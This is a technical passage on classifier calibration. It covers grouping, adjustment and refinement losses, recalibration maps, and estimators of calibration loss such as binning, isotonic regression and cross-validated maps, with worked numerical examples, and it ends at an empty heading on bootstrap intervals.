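A classifier can be both calibrated and highly accurate and still have grouping loss. If the two probabilities in the example are changed to 0.85 and 0.55, and the scores are recalibrated to 0.7 and 0.1, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and no other classifier has a lower error rate at a threshold of 0.5. Yet its probability is off by 0.15 for each of the 400 cases. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects passages from well-regarded works that equate calibrated scores with true probabilities. One comes from a 2016 encyclopedia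 entry by Peter Flach, who had helped introduce the concept of grouping loss.

Combining classifiers can reduce grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado construct two calibrated scores that each take the values 0.25 and 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both scores are 0.25, always happens when both are 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Either score alone has a Brier score of 0.1875. Their average has a Brier score of 0.156, although it is miscalibrated because it is 0.25 when the event never happens and 0.75 when it always does. Recalibrating the average lowers the Brier score to 0.125, the irreducible loss given both scores. Averaging therefore removes a grouping loss of 0.0625 and adds a calibration loss of 0.031, which recalibration can remove.

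### Correcting the average first

Part of the calibration loss comes from scores that are too high or too low on average. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, separate this part, which they call adjustment loss, from the rest. For the Brier score, the split is the usual one of a mean square into a squared mean and a variance:

E[(S − C)²] = (E[S] − π)² + Var(S − C)

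In the example, the mean score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 and the base rate π is 0.34. Subtracting the difference, 0.14, from every score gives adjusted scores of 0.76 and 0.06. The calibrated scores are 0.7 and 0.1, so the remaining calibration loss is 0.4 × 0.06² + 0.6 × 0.04² = 0.0024. The adjustment has removed 0.14² = 0.0196, or 89% of the calibration loss. It requires the base rate but not the outcomes of individual cases, so it is easier than full recalibration.

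For the log loss, the right correction multiplies each class's probability by a weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two classes, this multiplies the odds by a constant, as Platt scaling on the log-odds does when its slope is fixed at 1. In the example, the constant is 0.316 and the scores become 0.740 and 0.073. Their mean is again 0.34, and the log loss falls from 0.5229 to 0.4439.

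The full four-term decomposition of the example is:

| Term | What it compares | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment loss | raw and adjusted scores | 0.0196 | 0.0790 |
| Calibration loss after adjustment | adjusted and calibrated scores | 0.0024 | 0.0045 |
| Grouping loss | calibrated scores and true probabilities | 0.0250 | 0.0670 |
| Irreducible loss | true probabilities and outcomes | 0.1130 | 0.3724 |
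| Total | | 0.1600 | 0.5229 |

Kull and Flach prove that the additive shift never raises the Brier score and that the multiplicative shift never raises the log loss. Each shift can, however, raise the other loss. In their example of eight cases, a model gives 0.9 to four cases, three of them positive, and 0.3 to the other four, two of them positive. The mean score is 0.6 and the base rate is 0.625, so the additive shift adds 0.025 to every score. This moves 0.9 further from 0.75, the proportion of positives in that group, and raises the log loss from 0.717 to 0.732. The multiplicative shift lowers it to 0.715. For a second model, which gives 0.4 instead of 0.3, the multiplicative shift raises the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.237.

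An additive shift can push scores below 0 or above 1. The weights for a multiplicative shift always exist, but with more than two classes they must be found by search, and Kull and Flach's algorithm failed to converge on about one in a thousand artificial problems. With either procedure, an error in the estimated base rate may increase the loss by more than a small adjustment reduces it.

Some authors call scores "calibrated" when only their mean matches the base rate. A constant forecast of the base rate passes that test, and so do scores of 0.76 and 0.06 for groups that are 70% and 10% positive.

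### Imperfect maps understate the loss

In practice nobody knows C, so people measure the drop in loss from some particular map g. Since an imperfect map adds E[(g(S) − C)²] to the lowest possible loss, that drop is

measured gain = E[(S − C)²] − E[(g(S) − C)²]

Any map other than g(S) = C therefore underestimates the calibration loss. A map that sends 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3 misses the calibrated scores by 0.2 in both groups, so its own calibration loss is 0.04 and the measured gain is 0.022 − 0.04 = −0.018. The gain is negative, although a calibration loss cannot be, because the map's outputs are further from C on average than the raw scores were.

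Negative gains occur on real data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted order-preserving maps to four models of the German Credit dataset, using held-out data, and measured the gains on a separate test set. Recalibration lowered the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63 and that of the average of the two models from 0.52 to 0.75. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point to step-like distortions that the maps introduced. The Brier scores changed by 0.01 or less in every case, because the Brier score caps the penalty for a confident mistake and the log loss does not.

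A restricted family of recalibration maps can leave some calibration loss in place even with unlimited data. In the example, the best temperature removed only 0.0002 of the 0.022. An estimate of calibration loss that uses temperature scaling alone could therefore be too low by a factor of a hundred.

Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing map, so it cannot reverse the order of the scores. In the reversed version of the example, where the classifier swaps its two scores, the best such map gives every case the base rate of 0.34, which lowers the Brier score from 0.622 to 0.2244. The measured gain is 0.398, while the true calibration loss is 0.484. The remaining 0.086 would be counted as refinement loss, although a map that swaps the two scores would remove it.

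### Gains from smooth maps

If recalibration can use any map, the calibration loss can be large even when the scores are very close to perfectly calibrated ones. Suppose a classifier gives 0.5001 to every positive case and 0.4999 to every negative one, with equal numbers of each. A map that sends 0.5001 to 1 and 0.4999 to 0 makes the forecasts perfect, so the calibration loss is the whole Brier score, almost 0.25. Yet every score is within 0.0001 of 0.5, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

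In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues therefore consider only maps of the form s + η(s), where the correction η changes no faster than s does. They compare the largest gain in Brier score from such maps with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

E[(Y − S) η(S)]

over all corrections η that lie between −1 and 1 and change no faster than s. The smooth calibration error is proportional, up to constant factors, to the distance from the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

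(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gain from smooth maps ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The proof starts from the gain of a single correction η, which is 2E[(Y − S) η(S)] − E[η(S)²]. The second term only reduces the gain, and the first is at most twice the smooth calibration error, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let β = E[(Y − S) η(S)] for some allowed η. The smaller correction βη has a gain of at least 2β² − β² = β².

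In the running example both scores are too high, so the best η is −1 everywhere and the smooth calibration error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. A smooth map can make the needed corrections of −0.2 and −0.1, so the gain is the full calibration loss of 0.022, which lies between the bounds of 0.0196 and 0.28. For the classifier that outputs 0.5001 and 0.4999, the gain from smooth maps is about 0.0001, far below its calibration loss of 0.25.

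The same definition does not work for the log loss, where the gain from smooth maps can be arbitrarily larger than the smooth calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues instead apply the smooth correction to the log-odds and limit it to between −4 and 4. The gain is then at least twice the square of the smooth calibration error and at most four times the error, which are the earlier bounds with different constants.

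Błasiok and colleagues use their theorem to suggest why some neural networks are well calibrated without recalibration. A few extra layers can represent a smooth recalibration map, so a network that such a map would improve a lot could have lowered its loss during training. Logistic regression lacks this flexibility, so it can be miscalibrated even though it minimizes the log loss. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so recalibration offered no gain on the training data but a large one on new cases. They describe the step from their theorem to real training as heuristic.

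### Maps that merge scores

A one-to-one map, which sends different scores to different outputs, leaves the refinement loss unchanged because the groups of cases stay the same. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a nonzero slope are one-to-one. A map that merges scores can do damage. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the grouping loss after a map S′ = g(S) is

grouping loss of S′ = grouping loss of S + E[Var(C | S′)]

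The refinement loss rises by the same amount, since the irreducible loss stays fixed. If a map gives both groups in the running example the same output, the added term is the variance of C, 0.0864, and the refinement loss rises from 0.138 to 0.2244, the loss of the constant forecast. Merging two scores that have the same calibrated score does not raise the refinement loss, so the ideal map g(S) = C leaves it unchanged even when the map merges scores.

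Histogram binning merges all the scores in a bin. For a calibrated classifier and N bins of equal width, the added loss is at most 1/(4N²), or 1/(12N²) if the scores are spread evenly within the bins. With ten bins, that is 0.0025 and 0.0008. Both are small next to a calibration loss of 0.022, but binning can make a classifier worse if it already has little calibration loss, as has happened in experiments on trained classifiers. Isotonic regression also merges scores wherever its fitted curve is flat. A constant shift can too, if it pushes several scores below zero and the user replaces them all with zero.

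A non-decreasing map can make scores equal but never reverses their order, so it changes the ROC curve only through the ties it creates. Isotonic regression creates ties by pooling neighboring scores whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. This replaces the sample ROC curve with its concave hull, the smallest concave curve that lies on or above it. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by these concave curves.

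### Refinement loss and the ROC curve

Refinement loss and resolution can disagree with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), even though many authors describe them as measures of discrimination. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half.

Two classifiers can have the same AUC but different refinement losses. In this example, classifiers A and B each give only two scores, and the base rate is 0.5. A gives the high score to 80% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative ones. B gives it to 60% of the positive cases and none of the negative ones. Both have an AUC of 0.8. For A, the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the refinement loss is 0.160. For B, the 30% of cases with the high score are all positive, and two-sevenths of the remaining 70% are positive, so the refinement loss is 0.7 × (2/7) × (5/7)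 = 0.143. If A gave the high score to 82% of the positive cases instead, its AUC would be 0.81, higher than B's, but its refinement loss would still be higher too, at 0.154.

The gap arises because the refinement loss is a total of decision costs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that this loss equals the expected cost for users who always pick the best threshold for their own costs. At a cost ratio of c = 0.7, A costs 0.10 per case and B costs 0.06. At c = 0.4, A still costs 0.10 and B costs 0.12. B is better for every c above 0.5, A is better between 0.2 and 0.5, and they tie below 0.2. Doubling each classifier's average cost over all c gives the refinement losses again, 0.160 for A and 0.143 for B.

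*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows the same quantities as areas. It plots two curves of the user's cost, multiplied by 2, against c. One curve uses the best threshold for each c, and the other uses c itself as the threshold. The area under the best-threshold curve is the refinement loss, and the area between the two curves is the calibration loss.

The best-threshold curve depends only on the ROC curve and the base rate, and the base rate makes a large difference. At a base rate of 0.1, A and B each have the same ROC curve as before and an AUC of 0.8, but their refinement losses are 0.075 and 0.038. A constant forecast has a loss of 0.09, so B removes more than half of that loss and A only about a sixth.

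The link to the ROC curve also requires that higher scores go with higher frequencies. Reversing the scores in the running example changes the AUC from 0.82 to 0.18 but leaves the refinement loss at 0.138, because the groups stay the same.

Refinement loss also includes the irreducible loss, which is a property of the task. When two classifiers use the same features on the same cases, the irreducible loss is the same for both, so the difference between their refinement losses equals the difference between their grouping losses. This does not hold if the classifiers are evaluated on different populations.

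### Estimating the grouping loss

The refinement loss does not reveal how much of it is grouping loss, since that depends on Q, which nobody observes. In *Beyond Calibration*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Perez-Lebel and colleagues gave the first estimator for ordinary datasets. It estimates a lower bound in five steps:

1. Sort the test cases into bins by score, typically 15.
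2. Using half of the cases, fit a decision tree in each bin that divides the cases into regions by their features, so that the outcome frequencies differ as much as possible. For neural networks, the features are the values in the second-to-last layer.
3. On the other half, compute the observed frequency μ̂ⱼ in each region and ĉ in the whole bin, and take the weighted variance of the μ̂ⱼ around ĉ.
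4. Subtract the variance that sampling noise alone would produce.
5. Subtract the variance of C within the bin, which comes from binning and not from the classifier. A smooth curve fitted to the calibrated scores provides an estimate of it.

For a bin with n cases, nⱼ of them in region j, steps 3 and 4 give

Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(μ̂ⱼ − ĉ)² − [Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) μ̂ⱼ(1 − μ̂ⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − ĉ(1 − ĉ)/(n − 1)]

If two regions of 30 cases each have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.6, the raw variance is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0033, so a third of the apparent grouping loss is noise.

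The result is a lower bound because it leaves out differences within a region. If the tree separated the two halves of the 400 cases exactly, it would recover the full 0.025. If each region held three-quarters of one half and a quarter of the other, the frequencies would be 0.825 and 0.575, and the estimate would be 0.006. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the bound came close to the true value when the regions held only about a dozen cases each. Without the two corrections, the estimate was much too high.

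Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They tested them on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of the same classes. Because each class had few images, they measured only the top-label version. Most networks had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration by isotonic regression did not remove it. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. Its grouping loss was larger than its calibration loss. ViT L-16 had slightly higher accuracy and a lower estimated grouping loss.

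Tests on corrupted photographs gave similar results, but tests on ordinary ImageNet images found little or no grouping loss. BART, a language model, showed the same pattern when it had to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. It had grouping loss on five topics that were absent from its fine-tuning data, but there was no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics that were present. These results suggest that grouping loss grows when test cases differ from the training data. The findings of little or no grouping loss are weaker evidence than the positive ones, because a poor choice of regions would also produce a lower bound near zero.

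An upper bound would settle such cases, but *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that one is hard to obtain. The paper proposes training on pairs of labels for the same case, though most datasets have only one label per case. Two independent outcomes for a case with true probability Q are both positive with probability Q², so among cases with the same score, the variance of Q is the share of double positives minus C². In the group of 400, the share would be 55.25%, compared with 49% if every case had a probability of 0.7. The difference, 0.0625, is the grouping loss within that group.

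*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the estimator to language models' confidence scores for their answers, where the outcome is whether the answer is correct. It looks for subgroups of answers that have the same confidence but different error rates.

### When recalibration is enough for a decision

Grouping loss does not always make decisions worse. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a user with a fixed threshold t loses from each kind of error. Miscalibration adds a loss of |C − t| per case when the score S and the calibrated score C fall on opposite sides of t, and nothing otherwise. If C never decreases as S rises, moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating the scores.

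Whether grouping harms decisions depends on where the true probabilities lie relative to the threshold t. With t = 0.3, both halves of the 400 cases are above the threshold, at 0.95 and 0.45, so acting on all of them is right and the grouping loss does no harm. With t = 0.6, acting is wrong for the 200 cases at 0.45, but their recalibrated score of 0.7 is still above the threshold. Acting on them raises the average decision loss over the 400 cases by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.075.

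Q is unknown in practice, so the paper bounds the cost of grouping using C, t and the grouping loss. When C is above t, the cost is at least Var(Q | S) − (1 − C)(C − t), or zero if that is negative. For t = 0.6 this gives 0.0625 − 0.03 = 0.0325, less than half of the actual 0.075. For t = 0.3 it gives zero.

In experiments on language tasks, these bounds identified when fine-tuning the model improved decisions more than recalibration alone did. Multicalibration, which calibrates the scores within many subgroups of cases at once, reduced the losses from decisions further than ordinary recalibration and took less computation than fine-tuning. It can improve on ordinary recalibration because it uses the features as well as the score, so it can give different outputs to cases that the classifier scored alike.

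## Estimating calibration loss from a finite test set

Calibration loss compares each score S with its calibrated score C, but a test set contains only outcomes, not the true frequencies that determine C. Measuring calibration loss therefore requires an estimate of C, and errors in that estimate distort the result.

The simplest estimate of C is the observed frequency of the event among test cases with the same score. This works when a classifier outputs only a few different scores, as in the running example with 0.9 and 0.2. But most classifiers output a different score for almost every case. When no two cases share a score, the observed frequency for each score is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Replacing the scores with these frequencies gives a Brier score of zero, so the estimated refinement loss is zero and the estimated calibration loss is the entire Brier score. As Ferrer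 and Ramos note, this calculation makes almost any classifier appear to discriminate perfectly, although the same replacement would be useless on new cases.

Practical estimators therefore pool cases with different scores. Pooling too few cases leaves noise in the estimate of C, and pooling too many averages out real miscalibration.

### Binning

The oldest practical estimator sorts the test cases into M bins and treats all the cases in a bin as if they had the same score. If bin m has nₘ of the n cases, a mean score of s̄ₘ and an observed frequency of ȳₘ, the estimate is

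Σₘ (nₘ/n)(s̄ₘ − ȳₘ)²

This is the ECE formula with a squared gap instead of an absolute one.

Noise makes the estimate too high on average. Write pₘ for the true frequency in bin m. The observed frequency varies around pₘ with variance pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ, and squaring the gap turns this variation into a positive amount:

E[(s̄ₘ − ȳₘ)²] = (s̄ₘ − pₘ)² + pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ

Weighting by nₘ/n cancels nₘ, so the upward bias is

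(1/n) Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ)

Suppose the test set in the running example has 100 cases, 40 with a score of 0.9 and 60 with a score of 0.2. The bias is (0.21 + 0.09)/100 = 0.003, so the estimate averages 0.025 when the true calibration loss is 0.022. The bias grows with the number of bins. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with ten bins and true frequencies of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the calibration loss estimated from 100 cases averages 0.017, although the true loss is zero.

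The other two terms of the decomposition are also biased. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show that the usual formulas underestimate uncertainty and may err in either direction on resolution. For 100 cases drawn at random from the running example, the uncertainty is too low by 0.002 and the resolution too high by 0.001 on average. Ferro and Fricker propose a corrected decomposition. For the calibration loss, the correction subtracts an estimate of the bias from each bin:

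Σₘ (nₘ/n) [(s̄ₘ − ȳₘ)² − ȳₘ(1 − ȳₘ)/(nₘ − 1)]

Suppose 26 of the 40 cases with a score of 0.9 are positive, instead of the expected 28, and 6 of the other 60 are positive. The uncorrected estimate is 0.031 and the corrected one is 0.028. Both are well above the true loss of 0.022, because having two fewer positives than expected raises the estimate by 0.009. The uncorrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.013 here, four times its bias. The correction matters most when the true loss is small or there are many bins. The corrected estimate can be negative.

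Ferro and Fricker also show that no decomposition can be free of bias. In a bin with a single case, for example, an estimator can assign one value to a positive outcome and another to a negative one, so its average is a linear function of p. The target, (s − p)², is quadratic in p, so no choice of the two values matches it for every p. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) likewise prove in *V-ECE* that unbiased estimation is impossible even in the simplest setting.

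### Different scores in one bin

Binning can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 contains two equally common scores, 0.62 and 0.78, with true frequencies of 0.5 and 0.9. The mean score and the overall frequency are both 0.7, so the binned calibration loss is zero. Yet each score is off by 0.12, so the true calibration loss is 0.12² = 0.0144. More data would not help, because the two errors cancel within the bin.

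The binned terms also no longer add up to the Brier score. Within a bin, the mean squared error is

(s̄ₘ − ȳₘ)² + ȳₘ(1 − ȳₘ) + Var(s) − 2 Cov(s, y)

where the variance and covariance are those among the cases in the bin. If all the scores in a bin are equal, the last two terms vanish. In the example, the variance is 0.0064 and the covariance 0.016, so the two terms together come to −0.0256. The calibration and refinement terms alone would give 0.21, while the actual Brier score in the bin is 0.1844. A user who reports binned terms should therefore either add the extra two or say that the decomposition is approximate.

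The number and position of the bins can greatly change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width and got very different reliability diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of cases do not solve the problem, since cases with the same score may fall at the boundary between two bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, point out that binning amounts to fitting a recalibration map to the test data. One can therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, as for any other fitted model.

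A fixed number of bins doesn't give the exact calibration curve, even with unlimited data, unless the bins separate all the distinct scores. The number of bins therefore has to grow with the test set. With M bins of equal size, the variance of the estimated C scales as M/n and its squared bias as 1/M². The mean squared error in C is smallest when M grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and it then shrinks as n^(−2/3).

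### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues base their CORP method on it, an acronym for consistent, optimal, reproducible and PAV-based. PAV stands for pool adjacent violators, the algorithm that computes the fit:

1. Sort the cases by score and give each one its outcome, 0 or 1, as its fitted value. Cases with the same score start as one block, with their observed frequency as the fitted value.
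2. Find two neighboring blocks where the value on the left exceeds the value on the right.
3. Merge them and give the merged block the average of its outcomes.
4. Repeat until the values never decrease from left to right.

With six cases, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
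| After the second merger | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared error of the score | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Squared error of the fitted value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first violation is the 1 at a score of 0.3 followed by the 0 at 0.4, and the second is the 1 at 0.6 followed by the 0 at 0.7. Merging each pair gives an average of 0.5. If the case at 0.6 had been negative, it would have joined the first merged block and lowered its average to 1/3, and the negative case at 0.7 would then have lowered it to 1/4.

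The Brier score is 1.32/6 = 0.220 for the raw scores and 1/6 = 0.167 for the fitted values, so the estimated calibration loss is 0.053. Half the cases are positive, so a constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.250. The estimated resolution is 0.250 − 0.167 = 0.083, and the terms add up exactly to the Brier score of the raw scores: 0.250 − 0.083 + 0.053 = 0.220.

Neither the calibration loss nor the resolution can be negative in this method. PAV finds the non-decreasing map with the lowest loss on the test set. Leaving the scores unchanged and always forecasting the base rate are both non-decreasing maps, so the fitted values cannot have a higher loss than either. The same argument holds for every proper scoring rule because the PAV fit minimizes all of them. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that other recalibration methods do not generally have this property. They also show that under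 the Brier score the CORP terms equal those of the classical decomposition if the observed frequency at each distinct score never falls as the score rises. CORP would therefore have about the same upward bias as binning in the running example.

PAV fits its map to the same outcomes used to measure the loss, so the recalibrated scores look better than they would on new cases. In the six-case example, the fitted value at a score of 0.1 is 0 because the only case with that score was negative. If a new case with that score were positive, its log loss would be infinite.

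We can calculate the size of this bias for the six scores. Suppose they were perfectly calibrated, so that the case with a score of 0.1 was positive with probability 0.1, and so on. The true calibration loss would then be zero, but the average CORP calibration loss over all 64 possible patterns of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.113. The 0.053 in the example is less than half of this average, so it is no evidence of miscalibration.

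The bias shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose the scores are all different but carry no information, and every case is positive with probability 0.5. The true resolution is zero, but the average CORP estimate is

0.25 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n

which is 0.010 for 100 cases and 0.0002 for 10,000.

Dimitriadis and colleagues account for noise by drawing a consistency band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram. They keep the scores, draw new outcomes using each score as the probability, refit the map, and repeat this many times. The band covers the range of fits that chance alone would produce. One can compare an estimated calibration loss with its distribution under the same simulation, as in the six-case calculation. For a confidence band, they draw the outcomes from the PAV-fitted probabilities instead. Both methods assume the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, which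 may not hold for weather forecasts on successive days.

If the scores are continuous and the true frequency rises smoothly with them, the mean squared error of the fitted C shrinks like n^(−2/3). Binning achieves the same rate at best, and it requires the user to choose the number of bins. If the classifier outputs only a few distinct scores, the error shrinks like 1/n. If the true frequency falls anywhere as the score rises, the estimated calibration loss stays too low even with unlimited data, as with the reversed scores discussed earlier.

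### A map fitted on other cases

Both binning and isotonic regression usually estimate C from the same outcomes that they use to compute the loss. Ferrer and Ramos instead recommend fitting the recalibration map on separate data and measuring its benefit on the test set. If ĝ is the fitted map, their estimate is

calibration loss = average loss of S − average loss of ĝ(S)

with both averages taken over the test cases. They also report it as a percentage of the raw loss:

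relative calibration loss = 100 × (loss of S − loss of ĝ(S)) / loss of S

The percentage, about 14% in the running example, describes a concrete benefit, namely how much adding this recalibration step would reduce the loss.

When there are no spare cases, cross-validation serves the same purpose. One divides the test set into, say, five folds, fits a recalibration map on four of them, applies it to the fifth, and repeats until every case has a recalibrated score from a map that did not use its outcome. Related cases, such as several scans from one patient, need to be in the same fold. Otherwise, the map has in effect already used some of the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

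Under the Brier score, this estimate is too low on average by the map's error, E[(ĝ(S) − C)²]. Suppose we use five-fold cross-validation on 100 cases from the running example, and each map gives the observed frequency for each of the two scores. Each map uses about 32 cases with a score of 0.9 and 48 with 0.2, so its error averages 0.3/80 = 0.00375. The estimate therefore averages about 0.018, below the true 0.022, whereas the binned estimate averages 0.025.

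For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the true calibration loss is zero, and any error in the recalibration map makes the expected gain negative. Ferrer and Ramos recalibrated the outputs of 14 speech, image and language systems and then applied the estimator again. The second estimate of relative calibration loss was negative for all 14, between −0.1% and −2.3%. A small negative estimate is therefore normal for a classifier that is already well calibrated. A large negative estimate means that the map has too many parameters for the data or has the wrong shape.

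Berta, Braun and colleagues prove that the cross-validated estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration loss, for any number of classes, any proper scoring rule and any method of fitting the recalibration map. The proof requires independent cases and folds chosen without looking at the data. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

The theorem also gives a way to choose between maps, since a map with a higher cross-validated estimate has, apart from noise, recovered more of the calibration loss. A flexible map may recover more or less than a simple one, depending on the amount of data. But if one tries many maps on the same test set and reports the highest estimate, part of that estimate is due to chance, and it is no longer guaranteed to be biased downward. Replacing negative estimates with zero also raises the average estimate, which matters mainly for well-calibrated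 classifiers.

Berta, Braun and colleagues' own map starts with temperature scaling. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, then use the vector of scores to adjust the result. The trees only have to correct the errors that remain after temperature scaling, so at most 100 are enough. The map averages eight such models, each fitted with a different part of the training folds held out. On a laptop, this takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases for two classes and 2.6 seconds for more than two.

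The same procedure can estimate the average absolute gap, E|S − C|, which ECE is meant to measure. No proper scoring rule gives this gap, so Berta, Braun and colleagues use a loss that depends on the raw score. The estimate is the average over all cases of s − y where the map lowers the score and y − s where it raises it. In the running example, the correct map lowers both scores, so the estimate is 0.48 − 0.34 = 0.14. Of this, 0.08 comes from overconfidence, since 0.9 is too close to 1, and 0.06 from underconfidence, since 0.2 is too far from 0. A crude map may be accurate enough, because it only has to move each score in the right direction, whereas estimating the squared gap requires the right value.

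### Measuring the distance to the fitted map

We can also treat the output of a fitted map ĝ as the true C and compute the average distance between S and ĝ(S). For the Brier score, this expected-divergence estimate is the average of (S − ĝ(S))². It equals the drop in loss when ĝ(S) is exactly C, but may differ greatly from it when the map is imperfect.

The poor map from the discussion of imperfect maps sends 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3. Its expected-divergence estimate is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.070, more than three times the true calibration loss. The drop in loss is −0.018, which is correctly negative because the map makes the scores worse. If the outcomes followed the map, the Brier score of the raw scores would be 0.296, but it is 0.160. Ferrer and Ramos prefer the drop in loss because it measures the actual effect of the chosen map, however good or bad, while the divergence is meaningful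 only if the map is close to C.

The two estimates can differ even on the data used to fit the map. For the six cases above, the average squared distance between the scores and the PAV values is 0.020, but the Brier score drops by 0.053. The extra 0.033 arises because each merged block held two cases whose scores were in the wrong order, and the fit gave both the same value.

If the fitted map ĝ equals C plus random errors that average zero at each score, the divergence is too high by the map's mean squared error, and the drop in loss on new cases is too low by the same amount. If the map is too rigid, both estimates can be too low. For example, a map that leaves every score unchanged makes both estimates zero.

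### Estimating C for a whole vector of scores

With several classes, binning and isotonic regression still work for the class-wise and top-label versions of calibration loss, but not for the full version, which depends on the whole vector of scores. Even if probabilities are rounded to multiples of 0.1, ten classes allow 92,378 vectors.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) introduced the term "proper calibration error" for the full calibration loss under any proper scoring rule. Gruber and others later developed estimators for it.

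One approach replaces the bins with a weighted average. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the calibrated vector for a score vector s as

Ĉ(s) = Σⱼ k(s, sⱼ) yⱼ / Σⱼ k(s, sⱼ)

where yⱼ has a 1 for the true class of case j and 0 elsewhere, and the weight k is larger for cases whose score vectors are closer to s. They use the Dirichlet distribution for the weights because it is defined on probability vectors. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Comparing every case with every other takes a number of operations proportional to n², so 10,000 cases need about 100 million weights.

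Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, extend this estimator to every proper scoring rule with a differentiable entropy. They estimate the refinement loss from the vectors Ĉ, leaving each case out of its own average, and subtract that estimate from the average loss of the raw scores. The average loss is unbiased, so all the bias comes from the estimated refinement loss. For the summed Brier score, this estimate is the average of 1 − Σₖ Ĉₖ². Noise in Ĉ increases the sum of squares on average, so it lowers the estimated refinement loss and raises the estimated calibration loss, as it does with bins.

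Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues derive a bias that shrinks like 1/n and a typical error that shrinks like 1/√n. These rates describe the noise in a ratio of two averages. The weighted average also mixes cases with different true frequencies, which adds an error that goes away only if the bandwidth narrows as the test set grows. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, note that nobody knows the best kernel or bandwidth for a finite test set.

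Gruber and Bach propose a way to compare such estimators when the truth is unknown. For two independent cases with score vectors s and s′ and outcome vectors y and y′, they compute

Σₖ (sₖ − yₖ)(s′ₖ − y′ₖ)

The expected value of the product for a pair of cases, given their scores, is Σₖ (sₖ − Cₖ)(s′ₖ − C′ₖ). If the two score vectors are equal, this is the squared gap between s and C. An estimator can therefore be treated as a regression model that predicts the product, and the best estimator has the lowest squared prediction error on new pairs. Gruber and Bach use separate cases for fitting, for choosing settings such as the bandwidth, and for the final estimate.

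In the binary running example, 70% of cases with a score of 0.9 are positive. For two such cases, the product of their errors is 0.01 if both are positive, −0.09 if one is and 0.81 if neither is. These outcomes have probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the product averages 0.04, the square of the gap 0.9 − 0.7. Squaring a single case's error would also include the refinement loss. Averaging the product over all pairs of different cases in a group with the same score gives exactly the corrected binned estimate described above.

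The final estimate, however, uses the regression at pairs of cases with equal score vectors, and two randomly chosen cases almost never have the same one. Gruber and Bach therefore have to assume that the gap between s and C varies continuously. An estimator with low error on pairs with different score vectors could still be wrong for equal ones if it changed abruptly there.

A recalibration map fitted on held-out cases also works for several classes and needs no bins. The affine map on log scores has one parameter per class plus one more, so it needs far fewer cases than a kernel average over the full vector, but it misses any miscalibration that no map of this form can correct. A one-to-one map leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so the change in average loss equals the change in calibration loss, and checking whether the map improved the scores doesn't require an estimate of C.

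### Bootstrap intervals

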